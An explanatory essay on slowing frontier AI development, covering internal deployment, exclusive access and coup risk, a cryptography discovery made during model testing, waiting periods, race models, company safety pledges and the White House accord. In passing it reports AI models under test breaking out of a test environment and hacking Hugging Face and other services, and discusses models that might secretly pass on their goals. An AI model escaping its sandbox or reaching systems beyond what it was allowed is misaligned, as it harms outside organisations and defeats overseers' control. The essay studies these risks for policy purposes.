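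Apollo acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their own models when it wrote, so its argument rested mainly on incentives. Some evidence has appeared since. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, AI now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, and in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier.

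Writing eight times as much code in the same time speeds up the development of a new model by less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. If coding is a third of the work, the whole project goes only about 41% faster. The gain grows as AI takes over the other two-thirds, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

Most AI rules apply only once a company releases a model to outsiders, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Yet companies may set up a model differently for their own staff, give it more access to their systems and use it for more consequential work. Companies often fix problems in publicly released models after customers notice them, but internal use gets no such public scrutiny.

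### Exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. One of their concerns is that a group with exclusive access to the best AI would have planners, hackers and weapons designers that its opponents could not match. The group might be a few executives, or a head of government and some loyal officials. Others could not prepare if they did not know how capable the AI was.

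This danger depends on the gap between the leader's internal model and the best one that others can use. That gap is usually small now. Amodei, quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a few months could matter far more if AI did most of the research. In Gan's example, the second half of the takeoff lasts 2.9 months, so a company three months ahead would finish when its rivals were only halfway through.

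Releasing every model at once would narrow the gap, but it would also equip criminals. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, because AI was making sophisticated attack skills cheaper and easier to obtain (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

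Wide release can also speed up rivals, who can study what a model does and train their own on its answers. Amodei accepts that a leading company accelerates the whole field, although he thinks its example encourages others to adopt safer practices. Faster rivals would make it harder for one company to dominate, but would leave everyone less time for safety work.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups. A legislature's auditors, for example, could use a model that the executive branch also uses, without the company offering it to everyone. But each additional group that holds the model is another place from which someone could steal it or its discoveries.

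### A discovery made during testing

In December 2026, unreleased models affected millions of people who had never used them. The case concerns the cryptography that keeps internet traffic private and lets a browser check that a website is genuine. Much of it uses RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers but that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, had therefore issued "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics, and organisations were already planning to switch.

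On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws come from the mathematics itself, so they were there all along. The companies said the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government made the discoveries public three days before the companies confirmed them. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch immediately. In a statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.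 Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the advice that day.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had heard about the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and told people not to worry about their bank accounts.

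### The decision that could not wait

The discovery forced organisations that had already decided to replace their cryptography to reconsider how fast to do it. Earlier in the year, an executive order had moved the federal deadline for the switch from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). After the NSA's warning, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

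| Systems | Date for the switch before the warning | Response by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| US federal agencies | 2030 | NIST promised an earlier timetable for retiring old standards |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | No change, but officials stressed that the date was not optional |

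Keeping the models and methods secret did not remove the need to hurry. Two companies had found weaknesses independently, so a third developer might too, and the companies pointed out that not all AI laboratories are American.

Spies also have a reason to collect messages they cannot yet read. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA notice warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital switches encryption at the end of 2030 and a spy agency obtains a working attack in 2033. The agency can then read everything it intercepted before the switch, and the hospital cannot prevent this. If the hospital had switched at the end of 2027, three years of those messages would have stayed private.

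The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a rushed switch will be more expensive than a planned one and could take important systems down. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, writes that small firms will get some protection automatically from their cloud providers, but that those with critical data on their own networks are likely to struggle. These firms had no part in deciding how to handle the discovery, and they have to plan their response without knowing exactly what was discovered.

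### The decision that could wait

The companies did postpone publication. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact timeline of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic described both in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) because neither affected any system in use. Withholding the December methods made sense because they did affect systems in use. The companies can still publish them after most organisations have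 switched, whereas publishing them earlier could not have been undone.

The secret was hard to keep completely because officials could not tell people what to replace without giving clues. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that websites widely use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Whether or not they are right, other researchers now have an idea where to look.

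Partial disclosure also caused confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, which outside cryptographers judged impractical. Otto linked the NSA's warning to that attack, but the companies later said the two were unrelated. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to interpret the warnings. A clearer first announcement might have prevented some of this without revealing the methods.

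A few people therefore decided how much everyone else would know. Soghoian understands that experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they speak. He is also uneasy about the role of the NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes. If the agency already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them, the present rush was avoidable. He has no evidence that it did. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in whether to keep such a weakness secret.

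This is a mild version of the concern about exclusive access. A practical attack on common encryption would let whoever had it read other people's messages. Nobody has shown that such an attack exists, and the companies reported what they found instead of exploiting it. But the public had to rely on their good conduct, because outsiders did not know about the discovery.

The case also shows why a ban on internal use would be too broad. If the companies had built these models but never tested their mathematical abilities, the weaknesses would still have existed, and others could have found them. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

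### Waiting before internal use

Internal testing can also harm outsiders directly. In 2026, AI models being tested broke into real computer systems outside the companies testing them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that such breaches had renewed calls for curbs on AI.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much narrower than a ban on internal use, because staff can still test a new model during it. Amodei suggests that legislation should require 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic, which had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

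Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing.

Waiting to use a new model delays research slightly because researchers continue with the previous model, which is almost as good. Suppose each new model makes research 30% faster than the one before. In a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 10.8 days with the new one, so the company loses 3.2 days. In a 60-day wait, it loses 13.8 days. The total delay can exceed the length of one wait because the company waits again after each new model.

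A wait could be more useful for testing. Two weeks is enough to find a fault that appears often in short tasks, because computers can run many tests at the same time. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 tasks, testers who run 3,000 independent tasks have about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. For a fault that appears once in a million tasks, they would need to run about three million for the same chance.

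If a fault emerges only after a model has worked on something for a month, testers cannot find it sooner by using more computers. They could not see it in 14 days, but they might in 60 or 90. The longer wait would also give an outside laboratory time to repeat the company's tests and investigate odd results. Even 90 days would not be enough to show whether a model would secretly pass on its goals, if the evidence appears only in a successor that nobody has trained yet.

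A waiting period also would not have prevented the cryptography discoveries, because the companies made them during testing, which Anthropic's rule allows. The wait might have given the companies time to warn the government before using the models for further research. Outsiders cannot tell whether two weeks would have been enough, because the companies have not disclosed how long the discoveries took.

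The tests matter only if a bad result can extend the wait. Legislators could require a company that finds a serious fault to fix it before using the model for research, or to get an outside body's approval to continue.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and a White House agreement with AI companies recommended similar steps across the industry.

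An evaluator who stays for months could notice things that a test at the end of training would miss, such as a growing gap between the company's internal and public models, or executives using a model without its usual safeguards. Evaluators could also check whether staff obey the 14-day rule by looking at which models are running on the company's research computers. This monitoring would help with Apollo's worries about both hidden power and faulty models.

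Embedded evaluators would still miss a great deal. A handful of people cannot read all the code that AI writes at a large company, so they would need their own AI tools, preferably from a different developer. The company could also keep them away from its most sensitive projects. A legal right of access would be more reliable than an invitation, which the company can withdraw. Amodei includes embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation.

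Evaluators also need someone to report their findings to. Someone at Anthropic or OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 might have known about the cryptographic weaknesses well before the public did. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, but reporting only to the company would have left the decision with the people already making it. A law could always allow evaluators to report to a few named people outside the company and the intelligence agencies, such as members of a legislative committee who have security clearance.

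## How long can one company hold back while its rivals continue?

A company that tests a model for an extra month gives its rivals a month to catch up. How long it can hold back depends on how far ahead it is and how much it would mind coming second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

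### Trading safety for speed

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters. A weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting corners when μ is small, but gains little from doing so when μ is large.

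The teams' behaviour also depends on their enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with no enmity therefore values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it no better than a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only if its safety is more than Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, where *s* is the leader's safety, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up has no reason to try as long as

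s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e) and still win. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

The table shows the chance of disaster in races with μ = 2, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. Each figure is the chance as it stands before anyone knows how large the lead will be.

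| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. This doesn't hold when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

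More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's strength. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its own safety. Teams without this knowledge have neither reason. Today's leading AI companies can compare one another's released models but must guess at unreleased ones, so they are somewhere between the last two columns. More secrecy might reduce the pressure, but it would also make it harder for the companies to trust one another enough to agree to slow down.

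### Three companies and a shared danger

The 2013 model doesn't include time, and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time and lets any competitor cause one. It puts three companies into the takeoff model that Gan also used to study pauses. Each company chooses what share of its compute to use for developing stronger models and keeps that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

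A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins them all. If there is none, they compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Each company has a 33% chance of winning if all three finish together. If one finishes a year before two equally fast rivals, its chance rises to 55%.

Delay lets safety knowledge build up before AI reaches its most dangerous levels. Gan asks how much safety a company would demand in return for finishing a month later. He measures it by the fall in total hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole takeoff and comes to about 1.39 at full speed. A racing company accepts the extra month only if total hazard falls by at least

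Nr + κ(N − 1)π

*N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.0025), κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). With three companies, the result is about 0.083.

If the industry chose one pace for everybody, it would accept the month's delay for a reduction in danger of only 0.0025, because some company would still win the prize. A racing company would need a reduction 33 times as large, because it would fall behind its rivals by waiting and because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The other two companies bear the rest.

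Racing companies use half their compute on stronger models and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would use 0.06% of their compute on stronger models and finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that limited the delay to a year would still reduce the chance to 47%.

If only one company slows down, most of that benefit disappears. The rivals' response and the risks in the table come from Gan's results, and the restrained company's chance of winning the prize comes from his formulas.

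| Share one company spends on stronger models | Its chance of winning the prize | Share each rival spends | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 33% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 19% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 15% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 1% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A company that cut its spending to 10% would give up over 40% of its chance of winning, and the risk would fall by only seven percentage points. Its rivals would slow down slightly because they would have one less serious competitor. But if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the companies' value, the rivals would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

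The number of companies also matters. Two companies would use 11% of their compute to race and face a 53% risk, while four would use 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk.

These numbers describe an invented industry. Gan set κ so that racing companies would choose to spend 50%, so the model cannot show that competition is why real companies move as fast as they do. He also leaves out companies' revenue from customers during the takeoff. A company that slowed its research could use the spare compute to serve more customers, so it may lose less by holding back than the table suggests. If the danger at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would reduce it to about 4%, and competition for the prize would explain less of the difference.

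Spending more on safety helps much less without a common limit on speed. If all three companies raised the share of their spending that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, they would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace without any rule if each one immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, because none could get ahead by hurrying. This result is a poor guide to policy, since real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. But it shows how much of the hurry in the model comes from the hope of a private lead.

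### The chatbots that stayed inside

Two companies had working chatbots before ChatGPT and chose not to release them. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, but explained on its research blog that it was not offering a public demonstration because such models were difficult to make safe and unbiased. It presented a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and began letting small groups of Americans try a restricted version in August 2022.

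Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it tried to be careful even about demonstrating them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, according to CNBC, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more cautious than a small start-up because its reputation was at stake. But on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, based on LaMDA. It opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Anthropic had released Claude a week earlier, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed.

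Google held back for about three years while no rival had a popular chatbot, but for less than four months once one did. The problems it had cited in 2020 still existed. In Google's advertising for its chatbot, Bard, the chatbot gave a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Anthropic's reason for ending its restraint was more consistent with its reason for starting. Withholding a model to avoid speeding up a race has little point once the public has something similar. But a company with this policy lets its least cautious competitor decide when the public first gets the technology. OpenAI made that decision for capable chatbots, and Google and Anthropic only decided how long to wait before releasing their own.

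Their restraint did not remove the pressure on OpenAI. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first. A company that knows its rivals have unreleased models but doesn't know their plans may assume it has very little time.

### Promises to stop

A company could try to resist such pressure by promising in advance to stop under certain conditions. OpenAI made an unusual promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

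Later promises concerned a company's own models. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published frameworks of their own. All three have since given themselves more freedom to respond to rivals.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later wording |
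|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind | 2026: delay development if it is leading the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing any model whose risk remains "critical" despite safeguards | 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards are not ready | 2025: adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers take similar measures |

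Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. In an explanation partly quoted by the news site Futurism, it said the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others kept training. Because no law bound its competitors, Anthropic also expected its safety research to become outdated as they built more powerful models.

This reasoning fits the race models, in which the leader has room for some caution and a company that is behind achieves little by stopping. But the new condition is hard for outsiders to apply. Companies don't know exactly what their rivals have, so two of them could each believe the other is ahead, and neither would have to wait.

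OpenAI attached more conditions to its exception. It said that before relaxing its requirements it would confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was relaxing them, and check that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

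In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). A critical rating by itself therefore no longer keeps a model from the public. The release did not necessarily break OpenAI's 2023 rule, because that rule applied to the danger remaining after safeguards.

The changes are partly defensible. A company that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do may abandon the promise when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did, and people who relied on it will have no time to prepare. A conditional promise may last longer, and it could help the companies cooperate if each one promised to pause whenever the others did. But allowing a company to relax its safeguards when a rival does has the opposite effect, because one careless company can release all the others from their commitments.

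Such policies can still produce short delays. Anthropic's staff once spent almost a week checking whether a finished model had become dangerous enough to need stronger protections. They decided that it had not, and the company released it a few days late. A real pause could have made Anthropic lose its position in the market.

Amodei made a broader promise in November 2026, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The promise does not depend on what rivals do. But it has no measurable threshold, and the people who would make that judgment run a company founded on the belief that safe AI can be built.

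### Two delays in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI said that the pause had lasted two weeks and that its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, were still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller runs continued. OpenAI also moved resources to safety work, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

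OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than three weeks after that announcement. A company that pauses training can still sell models it has already trained, so customers may notice nothing for months. OpenAI's research also continued, and by early September its AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day that its human researchers worked.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained why the company was reluctant to slow down further. He wrote that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness and that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd. His argument has no obvious end point, since each new generation of dangerous AI would create a need for better defensive AI.

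Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to protect the weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions and values. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Most of the first group came from the teams that train models and run them efficiently. Customers could still use all of Anthropic's current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

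Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, given how short the companies' leads are. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. He says American companies usually lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months at most, and six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that.

These comparisons assume that starting a training run six weeks late makes the company six weeks late overall. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models until January, then use what they learn in the new run. He estimates that even the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff.

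The delay is also small compared with how much faster Anthropic has become. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company improving its models twice as fast would still make 77% more progress in a year than before.

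### Was the restraint profitable or just cheap?

Anthropic had been public for 11 days when it announced the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Investors did not punish the company for slowing down and may have rewarded it.

There are good reasons to think restraint might help a company's business. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, including by competitors. Business customers and employees may prefer a company that seems careful. Amodei says that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, a process he calls a "race to the top".

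The share price is weak evidence for any of this. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption using AI. Some investors may have bought shares because they now thought the company's technology was further ahead. Others may have judged that a six-week delay would hardly affect its profits. The rise therefore does not show that investors would welcome a more expensive delay.

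Some observers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether the company had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing what Anthropic had planned for November and how it is using the compute instead.

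Transferring staff to safety work seems to set Anthropic back more than the delay does. A company can make up for a late start, but more than 100 experienced people who stay in safety work will be missing from every later training run. Some of their work will partly offset this loss by helping Anthropic sell its models, since customers want AI that follows instructions.

OpenAI responded a few hours later with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The essay called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. This partly supports the idea that one company's restraint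 encourages restraint in others. But a limit on future superintelligence requires little of OpenAI now, and it is not the same as agreeing to wait until January.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its caution. Amodei thinks a company can encourage good practices without being in front, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind and still influence its competitors. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, so he sees little benefit in other companies matching them.

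The best reason for Anthropic to keep going is that a less careful company might otherwise build the most powerful AI first. A LessWrong reader illustrated this by supposing an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic finishes first, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic is one of three companies with equal chances of finishing first, the chance of a good outcome is about 67%, compared with 60% if Anthropic drops out. But this assumes that Anthropic's presence does not change how the others behave. If competition from Anthropic makes every company hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than seven percentage points whichever company wins, the world would be better off if Anthropic stopped.

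Gan's contest gives a rough idea of how quickly the disadvantage of holding back grows. Suppose a company is level with two rivals that do not slow down.

| Delay to the company's finish | Its chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 3 days | 33% |
| 6 weeks | 31% |
| 6 months | 24% |
| 1 year | 17% |

If Lifland is right about the effect of Anthropic's delay, it barely hurts the company's chances. Even six weeks would lower them by only about two percentage points, which a better reputation could plausibly make up. Holding back for a year while rivals continue would halve them, and Amodei hopes the industry as a whole can gain at least that much extra time. He has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

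## Can one country slow its whole industry?

Anthropic could accept a six-week delay because it was short. A company could wait much longer if its competitors had to wait too. The leading American developers might agree to slow down together, or the US government might make them. By December 2026 the developers had signed several statements but had not agreed on any limit. The government had forced two finished models off the market but had not limited the training of new ones.

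### Six months in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for an immediate six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to include all the main developers, and outsiders had to be able to verify it. In the meantime, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

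The New York Times reported that more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers, including Elon Musk, had signed the letter. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it attracted tens of thousands of signatures but that no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its intended rival to GPT-4. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, not agreeing to pause.

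The threshold would also have affected the companies unequally. OpenAI would have had to stop at once, because it already had GPT-4, while everyone else could have kept working until they caught up.

### A request from the staff

In July 2026, people inside the companies asked for help. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt to each new level of capability.

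A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories. They included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI researcher who now has his own company.

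Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories of the open letter wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count from the first evening, when 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These are small minorities, although senior employees were more likely to sign.

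Critics could ask why people who run AI companies need the government's help to slow them down. Anthropic had given an answer in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if the other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. Nobody could yet verify this, so the tools the employees requested would remove one of Anthropic's reasons for continuing. They would also make it easier to tell whether the company had meant what it said.

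Days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter urging the government to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Protecting open-source AI is hard to combine with slowing AI down, because a government cannot recall weights that anyone can download.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

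His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, so that others could check its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

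Only the second step would slow a whole national industry, and it is the vaguest. Under it, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had. A company could still move very fast if its safety work kept up. The rule would sensibly delay development most when safety problems were hard to solve, but it depends heavily on who decides that a problem has been solved.

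Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within hours, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Their endorsement supported a general aim but did not commit them to a particular speed.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text fills one page. It describes "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

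| Layer | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities and keep them from hacking other systems |
| Internal checks | Have a team make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| Outside checks | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems |

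The wording commits the signers to very little. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding national-security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, points out that the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could prove that a company had violated such a clause. Martin finds the word "will" only in a promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

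The accord's text is slightly firmer than that. It ends with the statement that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). But it sets no penalty for a company that does not. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

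Nothing in the accord limits speed. A company could adopt all four layers and still train models as fast as its chips allowed. Even if an auditor found a fault that took months to repair, the company would not have to stop training or postpone a release in the meantime.

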